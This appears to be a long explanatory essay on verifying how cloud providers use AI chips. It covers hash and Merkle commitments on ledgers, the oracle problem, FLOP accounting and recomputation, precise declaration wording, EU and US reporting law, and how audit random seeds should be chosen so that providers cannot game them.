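# Verifying cloud providers' compute use with ledger commitments and off-chain evidence

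## What a ledger can and cannot know about a data centre

Compute verification means finding out what a company did with its AI chips, using evidence that does not rest on the company's word alone. It attracts interest because training the largest AI models takes so much computation that it requires thousands of specialised chips, and these sit in data centres that have owners and addresses. A regulator or treaty body that wants to know who is training which models can therefore start with the owners.

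Many of those owners are cloud providers, companies that rent out chips by the hour. One way to hold a provider to account starts with having it declare how much compute it sold or used in a given period, who used it and for what. The provider could send this declaration to an auditor as a signed document. It could also put a tamper-evident trace of the declaration on a ledger, an append-only record that many parties keep in common (a blockchain is the best-known kind). And it could lock money in a smart contract, a program on that ledger that gives the money away if the auditor reports a violation. The ledger version has advantages over the signed document, but it can lead people to assume wrongly that a record is true because nobody can alter it.

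### Training runs and rented chips

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. During a training run, software feeds the model examples, measures how far off its output is, adjusts every weight slightly to shrink the error, and repeats this for weeks or months across many chips at once. Developers usually measure a run's size by its total floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers such as 1.5 and 0.2. Doubling either the number of weights or the amount of training data roughly doubles the total.

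Chips never reach their advertised speed for long, because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that a workload achieves, and it links rental time to compute:

FLOP = number of chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

In ten days (864,000 seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation, 100 chips that each have a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second perform about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP. At 20 per cent utilisation they perform half that, but the rental invoice is the same.

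Knowledge of a rented run is split between the developer and the cloud provider. The developer has the code, the training data, the weights and the logs, and can work out the FLOP total. The provider has the customer's account and payments, the list of machines, the hours, the electricity drawn and the volume of network traffic, but may not know whether the customer was training a model or serving a finished one to users. Because it controls the machines, it could often find out, but customer agreements limit this, and increasingly the hardware does too. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes confidential computing, in which a processor shields a program and its data from the operator of the machine, and dates its general availability on Nvidia's H100 chip to June 2024. An auditor has none of this evidence unless one of the companies hands it over. Some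 providers also train their own models, in which case a single company holds all the evidence and may have a motive to distort it.

Suppose a provider has 16,384 H100 chips and a reporting period of one 90-day quarter. Its declaration for the quarter lists one training run, of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The quarter contains 16,384 × 90 × 24 chip-hours, or about 35.4 million. An auditor has to establish both whether the declared run happened as described, with that total, and what the chips did in the hours the run did not use. The provider could report the run truthfully and still lie about the remaining hours.

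### Hashes, commitments and Merkle roots

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. SHA-256, a standard hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Its hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, while its hash of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. Anyone who has a file can compute its hash quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its hash or to find two files with the same hash.

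A hash therefore works well as a commitment, the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope. The provider publishes the short value now and shows the file later, and anyone can then check that the two match. A good commitment is binding, meaning the provider cannot find a different file that matches the published value, and hiding, meaning no one can learn anything about the file from that value before the provider shows it.

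A plain hash is binding but may hide very little. If the file holds only a FLOP figure to two significant digits, somewhere from 10^22 up to 10^27, there are only 450 possibilities, and a competitor can hash them all to see which one matches. The provider can prevent this by adding a long random value to the file before hashing it and keeping that value secret until it opens the commitment. Model weights hardly need this protection. Allen and colleagues give the example of a company that publishes a hash of its model's weights, which fixes the model without revealing it because nobody could guess a private list of billions of numbers.

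A Merkle root extends the idea to many records. Say the provider has four job records, A, B, C and D. It hashes each one, then hashes the hashes of A and B together, does the same for C and D, and hashes those two results into a single value, the root. To open record C alone, the provider gives the auditor C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The auditor recomputes the root from these and compares it with the published one. Records A, B and D stay hidden, provided that each has its own random value. The number of hashes the provider must supply grows slowly with the number of records. With one record for each of 16,384 chips, opening a record takes 14 hashes, because 2^14 is 16,384.

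### Ledgers and smart contracts

If a provider publishes a commitment only on its own website, it can later replace it. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), an introduction from the US standards institute NIST, explains how a blockchain makes such changes detectable. Users cryptographically sign their entries, called transactions, and the network groups these into blocks. Each block contains a hash of the previous one, so if someone edits an entry in block 1, that block's hash no longer matches the value stored in block 2. Many computers, called nodes, keep copies of the blockchain and follow a shared procedure, called consensus, to agree on the next block. To correct an old entry, a user adds a later one that supersedes it, and both remain visible.

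A ledger whose nodes all belonged to the provider's allies would be little more trustworthy than the provider's own website, so it matters who runs them. NIST (2026), in background notes for a workshop, distinguishes permissionless ledgers, which anyone can join, from permissioned ones, where an organisation or consortium admits the participants. A ledger for compute declarations might well be permissioned, with regulators and rival companies among the members. That would make it faster and more private, but NIST warns that the controlling parties can in principle block transactions or change the rules, and that a small membership makes collusion easier.

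Allen and colleagues compare the basic function of a blockchain to a public bulletin board on which every viewer sees the same messages in the same order. A smart contract, which need not be a contract in the legal sense, adds a program to the board. Suppose Alice deposits 10 coins in a contract that pays Bob if both of them sign a release before 1 June, and otherwise returns the coins to Alice. Once the coins are in, neither of them can override the rule, because every node runs the same program and reaches the same balance. The rule depends only on the two signatures and the date, which are already on the ledger.

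This design limits how the board can handle compute declarations in two ways. The board is public by default, so a provider would post a commitment and keep the declaration itself elsewhere. Computation on it is also limited, because every node that validates transactions has to re-execute each one, and users pay fees that keep programs small. This rules out the crudest form of verification, in which the contract repeats the training and compares results. A run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP occupies thousands of specialised chips when done once, so repeating it on every node would be impractical.

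### Why a contract cannot look at a building

Access is a deeper obstacle than cost. A smart contract cannot access even a fact that would cost very little to record, such as the current reading of a data centre's electricity meter.

The reason is that every node must arrive at the same state by running the same code on the same recorded transactions. *Oracles*, a documentation page for Ethereum, the most widely used ledger for smart contracts, gives the example of one node that executes a contract and gets 3 while another gets 7 from the same transaction. Consensus then breaks down, and there is no central authority to decide which node is right.

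Suppose a contract tells each node to read the meter at a data centre. A node in Frankfurt reads it at noon and gets 21.3 megawatts. A node in Singapore reads it three seconds later and gets 21.4. Both have followed the code correctly, but their results disagree. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives the same explanation, that outside calls return different results at different times. Nodes may also have to verify old blocks again later, as *Towards External Calls for Blockchain and Distributed Ledger Technology* (2021) points out, so a query to the meter next year would have to return today's reading. Designers therefore confine contracts to data already on the ledger, as *Distributed Download from an External Data Source in Asynchronous Faulty Settings* (2025) also explains.

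The workaround is to read the meter once and write the number into a transaction. The person, device or online service that does this is called an oracle. *A Penalty-Aware, Blockchain-based Cloud Monitoring System* (2026), a design for policing ordinary cloud services, uses this approach on Ethereum by putting outside data into one smart contract, which other contracts query. Every node then finds the same 21.3, whether it checks now or in ten years. But the nodes agree only on what the oracle wrote, so if it had written 12.0, they would all agree on 12.0. This dependence on the reporter is called the oracle problem.

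The rule against outside calls is partly a design choice. *Towards External Calls for Blockchain and Distributed Ledger Technology* mentions an earlier scheme for small private ledgers in which every node calls the same outside system, on condition that all of them get exactly the same response. Better engineering may make such calls possible in more cases, but that would not help much with the data centre, because the ledger would still receive whatever the outside server was set up to send. A blockchain can guarantee the integrity of data once it is recorded but not that the data was true on arrival, which is why Caldarelli (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, calls the problem epistemological rather than purely technical.

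Cryptography only partly closes the gap. Allen and colleagues note that an oracle can prove that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York. They add that a source's trustworthiness is often a strong proxy for the trustworthiness of its data. That seems right for weather services, but it is much less reassuring when a cloud provider is reporting on itself. Misplaced trust in oracles has already caused losses elsewhere. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* reports that financial applications on blockchains lost over $400 million to 41 oracle manipulation attacks in 2022.

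### What a contract can do about a training run

The contract can only fix a record's contents at a point in time, move assets it already holds, and issue permissions that outside parties choose to obey or outside systems are built to obey.

A ledger can fix a record's content and date without an oracle. The provider posts its commitment and the contract stores it with the date. After that, neither the provider nor a friendly auditor can backdate the declaration or swap it for another. If the provider later opens a record, the contract can check that it belongs under the Merkle root posted earlier. The contract can also detect a missed deadline, because the ledger shows whether a commitment due by 10 April, for example, has arrived.

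A contract can only move assets it already holds. If the provider has locked $50 million in the contract as a bond, the contract can pay that money to the regulator, but it has no control over the provider's bank account, chips or staff. A missed deadline can trigger the transfer without an outside report. Almost any more interesting trigger, such as the provider training a model it did not declare, has to be reported to the contract by someone.

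A permission works in the opposite direction, from the ledger out into the world. *Oracles* gives the example of a smart lock that opens once a user has paid a fee on Ethereum. The contract only changes a record, and the lock opens because somebody has wired it to follow that record. A contract could likewise mark a training run as permitted or not, and a chip with suitable hardware might work only if the mark is present. A bank or an insurer could also agree to deal only with providers in good standing on the ledger. In each case the ledger depends on equipment or people to enforce the permission, so an owner who replaces the smart lock with an ordinary one can get through the door whatever the ledger shows.

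### Automatic triggers as commitment devices

Money behind an automatic trigger belongs to an older family of devices for making promises and threats believable. Anni Leskelä examines these devices in her essay *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, which also has a version titled *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* from the Center on Long-Term Risk, where she worked. She considers how, in a future with several powerful AI systems and no dominant one, the systems could convince one another that they will do what they announce. She discusses AI systems that can read each other's source code, a shared arbitrator and networks of partial trust, and covers automated mechanisms in the second half of the essay.

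Leskelä sees simple commitment devices as attractive because they separate a promise from the complicated mind that makes it. If a mechanism is simple enough, outsiders can see exactly how it will respond. Her examples are Soviet nuclear control systems that sensor readings alone could presumably trigger, companies that sink money into assets they cannot redeploy, and armies whose mobilisation is too costly to reverse. But she is fairly sceptical of such devices, because the intelligent party who sets one up may have arranged the surroundings so as to defect after all. The devices also adapt badly to surprises and are probably too simple to represent most of the interesting contracts. Writing a good trigger condition also requires a good understanding of the environment, and nuclear weapons have nearly been launched by mistake over details such as weather anomalies.

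Leskelä's essay does not discuss ledgers, smart contracts or cloud compute, and it mentions computing power mainly as something a central arbitrator would need in large amounts. The only mention of a blockchain is in a reader's comment, which suggests that an AI agent might use one to commit in advance to running a particular neural network. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists smart contracts, cryptographic protocols and trusted hardware as ways to delegate commitments to machines, including commitments that depend on states of the world.

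Leskelä's argument largely applies to smart contracts. Her worry about complexity is weaker here, because a contract on a ledger is about as transparent as a mechanism can be and can express far more elaborate rules than a tripwire can. Her worry about triggers applies in full, because a contract depends on outside reports about "states of the world". A provider that knows which building has the meter can move a job to another building. A faulty meter can cost an honest provider its bond, and ledger transactions are hard to reverse. Leskelä also remarks that crude mechanisms are better suited to destructive threats than to complex voluntary trades. A bond that the provider forfeits on a bad report is closer to a threat than to a trade, so it may be among the easier things to automate.

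### A false declaration, correctly recorded

The provider with 16,384 H100s in the earlier example might also have run a second training job that quarter, of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, for a customer who did not want attention. In its declaration, the provider lists the run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and states, "No other training run took place."

The provider then follows the procedure exactly. It adds a 256-bit random value to the file, computes the hash, puts the hash in a transaction, signs it and submits it on 5 April. The nodes confirm that the signature matches the provider's key, the fee is included and the transaction has the right format. The contract stores the hash and the date, and the network adds further blocks after the one containing the transaction.

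A year later an auditor asks for the file. The provider hands it over with the random value, the auditor computes the hash, and all 64 characters match. The auditor now knows that this file existed on 5 April, that someone with the provider's key committed to it, and that nobody has changed it since. The file's statement about other training runs is still false, but the auditor can't tell this from the hash, because nobody has compared the file with the chips themselves.

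Caldarelli discusses a close parallel, academic certificates. A forger can put a fake MIT degree on a blockchain but cannot sign it with MIT's key, so the lack of a valid signature exposes the forgery. If MIT itself uploaded a false certificate, the ledger would not reveal it. Caldarelli dismisses that case as "evidently hilarious", and he is probably right about a university, which depends on the credibility of its degrees. But a cloud provider with a secret customer may gain from signing a false statement about its own conduct, so a genuine signature is little evidence that the statement is true.

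The false record still has some value to the auditor. If an invoice, a power log or a former employee later points to the second job, the provider cannot produce a different declaration and claim to have filed that one all along. But the contrary evidence has to come from outside the ledger, and the declaration has to be precise enough for the evidence to contradict it. "No other training run took place" is not very precise. The provider could say that the second job was an experiment or an adjustment to an existing model, and that it never counted such things as training runs.

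## Writing a compute declaration that can be checked

Before anyone hashes a compute declaration, it has to be specific enough for an invoice or a power log to prove it wrong. It has to define the chips covered, the period, the customer, the unit, the counting rule and the claim.

| Entry | Too vague | Precise enough to contradict |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | "our H100 cluster" | 16,384 H100s, with serial numbers and sites |
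| Period | "the first quarter" | 00:00 UTC on 1 January to 00:00 UTC on 1 April |
| Customer | an account name | the legal entity, its registration number and its ultimate owner |
| Unit | "compute" | FLOP, where a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two |
| Counting rule | "the training run" | pre-training plus all later fine-tuning, without abandoned experiments |
| Claim | "No other training run took place" | "No other run on the listed chips exceeded 10^23 FLOP" |

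The claim in the last row also needs a rule for combining jobs. A developer can stop a run, save the weights and start again under a new job number, so the declaration should treat all jobs that train the same weights as one run. A run can also span two reporting periods. If it uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP before 1 April and the same amount afterwards, neither quarterly figure reaches 10^25, although the total does. Each run therefore needs an identifier and a running total that carries over between periods.

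An inspector can compare declared serial numbers with those on the hardware in the racks, though a determined company can fake the stickers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers to stand in for equipment already shipped illegally to China.

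The customer entry also has to cover the provider's own use. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that an AI company with its own data centres should not escape the rules by classing its usage as internal.

### Three claims that need different evidence

A declaration tends to combine several claims. Writing them on separate lines is useful because good evidence for one may be worthless for another.

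The declaration "This run used at most 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP" covers a single job. An auditor can test it against the developer's training records and the time the job spent on the chips.

"This customer received 16,384 chips for 68 days" describes what the provider delivered. It can be checked directly against invoices and allocation logs, and it can be true even if the customer left the chips idle or ran a dozen small jobs on them. It still limits what the customer could have run on those chips because, as Heim and colleagues point out, the total compute a customer used is an upper bound on any single workload, even when nobody knows what the workload was.

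The claim "No other run on these chips exceeded 10^23 FLOP" is about everything the provider left out of the declaration, so evidence about the declared run can't establish it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) outlines what would be needed: a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, someone verifies the registry, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

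### Working out one customer's total

Avellar and Grunewald would have the cloud provider apply the formula given earlier to each customer, multiplying peak speed by utilisation, active seconds and the number of chips. The provider in the running example has as many chips as Meta used to train its model Llama 3.1 405B, and its declared run is the same size. An H100 has a peak of about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. Suppose that the customer had all 16,384 chips for 68 days, or about 5.88 million seconds, and that the run achieved 40 per cent utilisation. Then:

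9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 × 5.88 × 10^6 × 16,384 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The provider can read the number of chips and the seconds from its own records, but utilisation is less certain. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's research centre, gives a typical range of 20 to 60 per cent for language-model training. The declared run would take 45 days at 60 per cent utilisation and the entire quarter at 30 per cent. A provider hiding other work therefore has a reason to declare a low figure, because the run then appears to occupy time the chips spent on that work. At 40 per cent, the run would leave 22 days of the quarter free, and the secret job of 5 × 10^24 FLOP from the earlier example would need about nine of them.

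The chip's peak depends on the number format. Erben and colleagues note that 8-bit arithmetic typically runs about twice as fast as 16-bit, so the declaration has to state which format the run used and when it switched. Experts can also disagree about the peak. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. The same formula gives about 38,000 with the peak used above. Their estimate implies a peak of roughly 6.3 × 10^14 operations per second, which is more than a third lower.

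A second method calculates compute from the model instead of the chips. Training text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per weight, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about four. Training a model with N weights on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations. (For models that use only some of their weights on each token, N is the number in use.) With 405 billion weights, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. Erben and colleagues compare this shortcut with a more detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, which gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, and put the difference at about 6 per cent.

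They recommend that developers report both estimates, so that a regulator can look for discrepancies. This is a good idea, but the comparison is only useful if utilisation is measured independently of 6 × N × D, for example with counters on the chips. Engineers often calculate utilisation by dividing 6 × N × D by the number of operations the chips could have done at peak speed. If the provider puts that utilisation into the hardware formula, the result will always be 6 × N × D.

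### When the chips do the same work twice

Those counters will often give a higher total than 6 × N × D, even when the declaration is honest, because training commonly repeats some operations to save memory. The forward pass produces intermediate results called activations, which the backward pass needs, and storing them all can fill a chip's memory. NVIDIA's *Activation Recomputation*, a page of software documentation, describes the common remedy, which is to keep some activations, discard the rest and compute them again when the backward pass needs them.

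The total therefore depends on whether repeated operations count. Model FLOP are the operations the training method requires, each counted once. Hardware FLOP are all the operations the chips executed. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a practical guide to compute accounting, applies the same distinction to utilisation, where recomputing a forward pass raises hardware utilisation but leaves model utilisation unchanged.

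If the software repeats the whole forward pass, it performs eight operations per weight per token instead of six. The declared run then comes to 3.8 × 10^25 model FLOP and about 5.1 × 10^25 hardware FLOP. Utilisation is 40 per cent counting model FLOP and 53 per cent counting hardware FLOP, and the chips were busy for 68 days either way. Repeating only part of the forward pass adds fewer operations.

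A gap this large can put a run over a legal threshold. A run of 9 × 10^24 model FLOP is below a threshold of 10^25, but with full recomputation the chips perform 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Crashes widen the gap because the chips must redo any unsaved work. For a declared total of 10^25 model FLOP, full recomputation brings the hardware total to 1.33 × 10^25, and redoing an eighth of that work after crashes brings it to 1.5 × 10^25.

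If a declaration gives a total in "FLOP" without specifying what it counts, an auditor who reads 5.1 × 10^25 from the counters may conclude that an honest provider concealed a quarter of its compute. A dishonest provider can blame recomputation for the whole gap of 1.3 × 10^25, which is more than twice the size of the secret job. Declaring both totals, along with the recomputation settings and the amount of work lost to crashes, is an easy fix.

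The FLOP is also ambiguous as a unit. Chips usually perform a multiplication and an addition in one instruction. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some measuring software counts this instruction as one FLOP, while chip specifications usually count it as two. A provider that mixed the conventions could report 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP for the same run without altering any logs.

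### Which jobs belong to the run

Even with the unit settled, people disagree about which work to include. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) found no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Published estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a wide range of data. The recitals of the EU's AI Act also count synthetic data generation, in which one model writes training material for another, and fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model with further examples.

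Erben and colleagues would count computation that directly contributes to the final model's weights and exclude abandoned experiments. On that principle they would also exclude synthetic data, though they acknowledge that the Act's recitals list it. The disagreement matters more now. Pre-training once made up 90 to 99 per cent of total compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, but developers now rely heavily on synthetic data and on further training in reasoning, and counts often omit both.

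Suppose the customer also used 10^25 FLOP to have an older model write training examples. The run's total is either 3.8 × 10^25 or 4.8 × 10^25, depending on whether the applicable rule counts that work. It is hard for the cloud provider to decide which total to declare, because from the outside the older model's work looks like ordinary use by customers. The provider would do better listing each large job separately, with its own total and the customer's description, so that whoever applies the rule can add up the jobs that count. The record would then also remain usable if the law changed.

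### One customer, several providers

Suppose a developer needs 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and doesn't want to report it. It rents 16,384 H100s from one provider for a week, moves the partly trained weights to a second provider for another week, and finishes with a week at a third. At 40 per cent utilisation, each provider supplies about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. All three file accurate declarations, and none lists a customer above 10^25 FLOP, so an auditor could check every log and find nothing wrong.

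The reports become useful only once someone adds them up, so Avellar and Grunewald say provisioning audits would likely need an information-sharing platform among cloud providers, similar to those banks use to spot fraud. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers also look at how fast a customer uses compute. A customer running 16,384 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 18 days, so each provider has grounds to ask questions in the first week. Checking the rate works less well against a customer who spreads the job across many small clusters at the same time, because each cluster's rate, like its total, looks modest.

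Adding up a customer's compute across providers also requires every provider to recognise the same customer. Providers already hold names, billing addresses, payment details and internet addresses, but Heim and colleagues caution that customers can fake much of this. For the few customers who rent enough chips to train a leading model, they point to banks' "enhanced due diligence", which can involve commissioning intelligence reports on the people who ultimately own a company. Avellar and Grunewald propose similar checks for high-risk chip exports, in which the seller would collect the buyer's ownership structure, directors, intended use and sites, then screen the names against sanctions and export-control lists. They rate these checks as moderately effective, but give a low rating to comparing a customer's stated use with its line of business, since a sophisticated buyer can set up a front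 company whose business would explain the chips.

### What provisioning audits would involve

*Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that compute providers secure the models and data on their machines, keep records of who used how much compute, verify what customers tell them, and cut off customers who break the rules. Keeping records is easier than verification, because providers already need most of the records for billing and maintenance. Heim and colleagues think providers could usually tell large-scale training from other work by the number of chips, how steadily they run, and the traffic between them. In one experiment they cite, a classifier distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 per cent accuracy. But the researchers in such studies mostly generated the workloads themselves, and a 5 per cent error rate may be far too high if each error means reporting an innocent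 customer to a regulator. Verification is also harder when customers disguise their workloads.

Avellar and Grunewald propose a record-keeping procedure for audits that would check compliance with a possible future US export control, a limit on how much compute foreign cloud providers may sell to certain customers. A provider would first gather its allocation logs and its billing or usage records, along with data on utilisation or power draw where it has them. It would then apply the formula to each customer, add up that customer's jobs and compare the result with the chip-hours it billed. Twice a year, it would send the totals and supporting records to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, or to an accredited auditor. Avellar and Grunewald suggest limiting this to large customers in high-risk places.

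They call the method novel and relatively invasive. They rate its effectiveness as medium, which they define to mean that a sophisticated actor can get around it. The ratings are their own judgement and are not based on tests.

A "Medium" rating seems fair if the provider is merely careless but too high if it is dishonest, because the provider performs all four steps itself. Comparing the jobs with the billed hours will catch a clerical error or a forgotten job, but a provider that ran a secret job can leave it out of both the logs and the bills. The procedure also allows a default utilisation where the provider has no measurement. With a default of 30 per cent, the declared run would be reported as about 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is a quarter too low, even if nobody lied. Avellar and Grunewald concede that most of their mechanisms rely to some degree on documents that the exporter or chip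 owner could falsify, but argue that using several together still makes cheating harder.

Heim and colleagues call for more outside scrutiny, and possibly a whistleblower scheme, for providers that train their own models or partner closely with a developer.

### Who has to report under existing law

No law described here requires the full declaration set out above. The existing thresholds apply mostly to the developer of a model, and only to a limited extent to the cloud company. The term "provider" is confusing because in EU law the provider of a model is the company responsible for it, which may own no chips.

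Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. The developer must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold and keep records of how it estimated the total, according to *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (WilmerHale, 2025). The developer can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not pose such a risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The example run, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is well over the threshold.

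An annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines covers how to estimate training compute, including from the hardware. Estimates must be accurate to within 30 per cent, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Full recomputation raises a total by 33 per cent, so if a declaration doesn't state whether it counts model or hardware FLOP, the difference between the two could exceed the permitted error.

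In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 also set a reporting threshold for developers, at 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Before that, in early 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed a rule that would have required US cloud providers to verify foreign customers' identities and report large training runs by them. The identity checks would have applied to every foreign customer of any size, and critics objected that this would harm privacy and competitiveness while doing little against cyber threats.

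Avellar and Grunewald report that US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access as of July 2026. The Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote use of advanced chips, was still a bill in Congress. BIS can already attach cloud restrictions to a chip export licence. Americans who provide services for training AI models may also need a licence if they know the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for organisations based in countries under a US arms embargo. That duty depends on what the provider knows about the customer, which is one more reason for a declaration to name the ultimate owner.

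In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which set thresholds of 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million, but the governor vetoed it. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also place their duties on developers, not on the companies that rent them chips.

Enforcement of the EU threshold still starts from the developer's own calculations. The AI Office's full enforcement powers were due to take effect in August 2026, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The Office can compare a developer's hardware estimate with its model-based estimate and ask about any gap. Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the Act gives legal authority to then request the cloud provider's logs, and they expect cloud companies to resist anything that could compromise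 their clients' confidentiality.

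## Committing the declaration and the training record to a ledger

A provider can rewrite even a precise declaration after learning what the auditor plans to check. Committing to the records prevents this, but only if the provider does so before the auditor reveals the planned checks.

The provider in the running example must commit two records. It completes the first, the declaration with its allocation logs, when the quarter ends. The second, the record of the training run, grows throughout the run's 68 days. The developer's software has to produce most of the training record, so a provider that rents its chips to a developer needs that developer's cooperation.

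### The order of the procedure

The same procedure works for both records:

1. Serialise the records, which means turning each one into bytes by a fixed rule.
2. Add a secret random value to each record whose contents someone could guess.
3. Build a Merkle tree over the records.
4. Publish the root.
5. Hash each later root together with the one before it, so that the roots form a chain.
6. Close the record, after which nobody can add to it.
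7. Reveal the audit seed, a random value that selects which records the auditor will open.

The record needs an exact serialisation format because a hash depends on every byte. "3.8e25" and "38000000000000000000000000" are the same number but have unrelated hashes, so an honest provider that updates its software may be unable to open its own commitment. A loose format also helps a dishonest provider. If a record puts the job number and the number of chips together with no separator, "123" can mean job 1 on 23 chips or job 12 on 3 chips, and the provider can pick the reading later. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes an auditing protocol that fixes the format down to the byte, including the width of every integer.

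The protocol also gives each record its own 32-byte random value. If all the records shared one value, opening any of them would reveal that value, and the auditor could then test guesses about the contents of the others.

Hashing each record together with its position in the tree prevents a provider asked for record 700 from handing over record 500 from under the same root. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a design for checking outsourced training, does this. Chaining the roots then fixes the order of the trees. The record also needs a closing step, because otherwise a provider that dislikes the auditor's selection could claim that the record was unfinished and add to it.

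### When the provider knows or influences the seed

Suppose the declaration contains one record for each chip on each day of the quarter, or 1,474,560 records. The secret job from the earlier example took all the chips for about nine days, so it accounts for 10 per cent of the records. After the provider commits, the seed determines which 100 records the auditor compares with evidence that would expose the secret job, such as a power log. The chance that none of the 100 covers the job is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000.

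If the provider learns the seed on 1 January, it can keep the secret job off those 100 chip-days and lose almost nothing. If it learns the seed after the quarter but before publishing the root, it only has to forge evidence for about ten chip-days instead of 147,456. The same problem appears in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early proposal in which AI chips log hashes of the weights in their memory. The chips would do this at random moments, because a provider that knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just beforehand.

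A provider that can't predict the seed may still be able to influence it. If the auditor derives the seed from the published root alone, the provider can change the random values in its file, recompute the root and see which records the auditor would open, all before publishing anything. In an example from Karamuk and colleagues, the auditor opens 100 of 1,000 records. If 50 of the 1,000 are bad, a single draw has a 0.45 per cent chance of missing them all. The provider would therefore need about 220 tries on average to find such a draw, which a laptop could finish within a minute.

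The seed must therefore include something that did not exist when the provider published the root. Even then, the provider could publish five versions of the same file, wait for the seed and show the auditor only the version with the most favourable selection of records. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that a provider with ten bad records in 1,000 escapes detection 35 per cent of the time with one commitment and 88 per cent of the time with five. The provider could also abandon an unfavourable selection, blame a technical failure and start again.

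Their remedy is to agree on a name in advance, such as "first-quarter declaration", accept only one commitment under that name, and treat the audit as failed if the provider doesn't open what the seed selects. A smart contract can enforce the one-commitment rule without an oracle. But the name has to belong to a legal entity the auditor has identified, or the provider can file again through a subsidiary.

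### An auditor's seed or a public one

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) contains the most detailed design for committing to a training run. In its main option, the auditor picks the seed and publishes a commitment to it before training starts. After the record closes, the auditor opens the commitment so that everyone can check the selection. The commitment hides the seed from the provider during training and stops the auditor from changing it after seeing the record.

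Outsiders still can't tell whether the auditor secretly gave the provider the seed. This may be tolerable when a regulator audits a company for its own purposes, but it is much less so under a treaty, where an auditor might want its own country's providers to pass.

Public randomness removes this risk. Karamuk and colleagues use drand, a network whose independent operators jointly produce a random value every three seconds. Nobody can predict a value unless a threshold number of operators collude, and anyone can check it afterwards. Su and colleagues propose hashing the provider's posted roots together with either a value from a randomness beacon like drand or the hash of a later block on the ledger. The beacon seems the better choice, because whoever produces a block may be able to discard it if its hash selects records they don't want checked.

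One weakness of a public value is that the provider learns it at the same time as everyone else. A provider that can backdate its commitment by ten seconds can choose its records after seeing the draw, so the scheme needs a trustworthy record of when the commitment arrived. A ledger works well for this if the rules leave a comfortable gap between the commitment deadline and the draw.

The seed can also combine the two sources, as a hash of the auditor's committed value and a later beacon value. The provider can then predict it only by corrupting both the auditor and the beacon. The auditor could still spoil the audit by refusing to open its value, so the rules need to specify who bears the consequences if it does.

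### The 2026 training record

In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the developer publishes one value before training:

h_commit = H(H(arch_spec) ∥ MerkleRoot(dataset) ∥ MerkleRoot(w0))

H is a hash function, and ∥ joins values end to end. The first part, arch_spec, is a machine-readable description of one training step. It covers the model's layers, the number formats, the order in which the chips add numbers, how machines exchange data, and the rule for picking each batch of training examples. The dataset root fixes the examples, and w0 is the weights before training. The auditor sees only a hash of the description, so the model's design stays private.

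The formula adds no random value to that description. The description does contain the seed that shuffles the training data, which is unrelated to the audit seed. That seed would serve the same purpose as a random value if it were long and secret, but not if it were guessable, such as 42. The inputs must also be serialised in a consistent order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the dataset before the weights in this formula and after them in the extended version, which is harmless in a paper, but software that mixed the two orders would produce hashes that never match.

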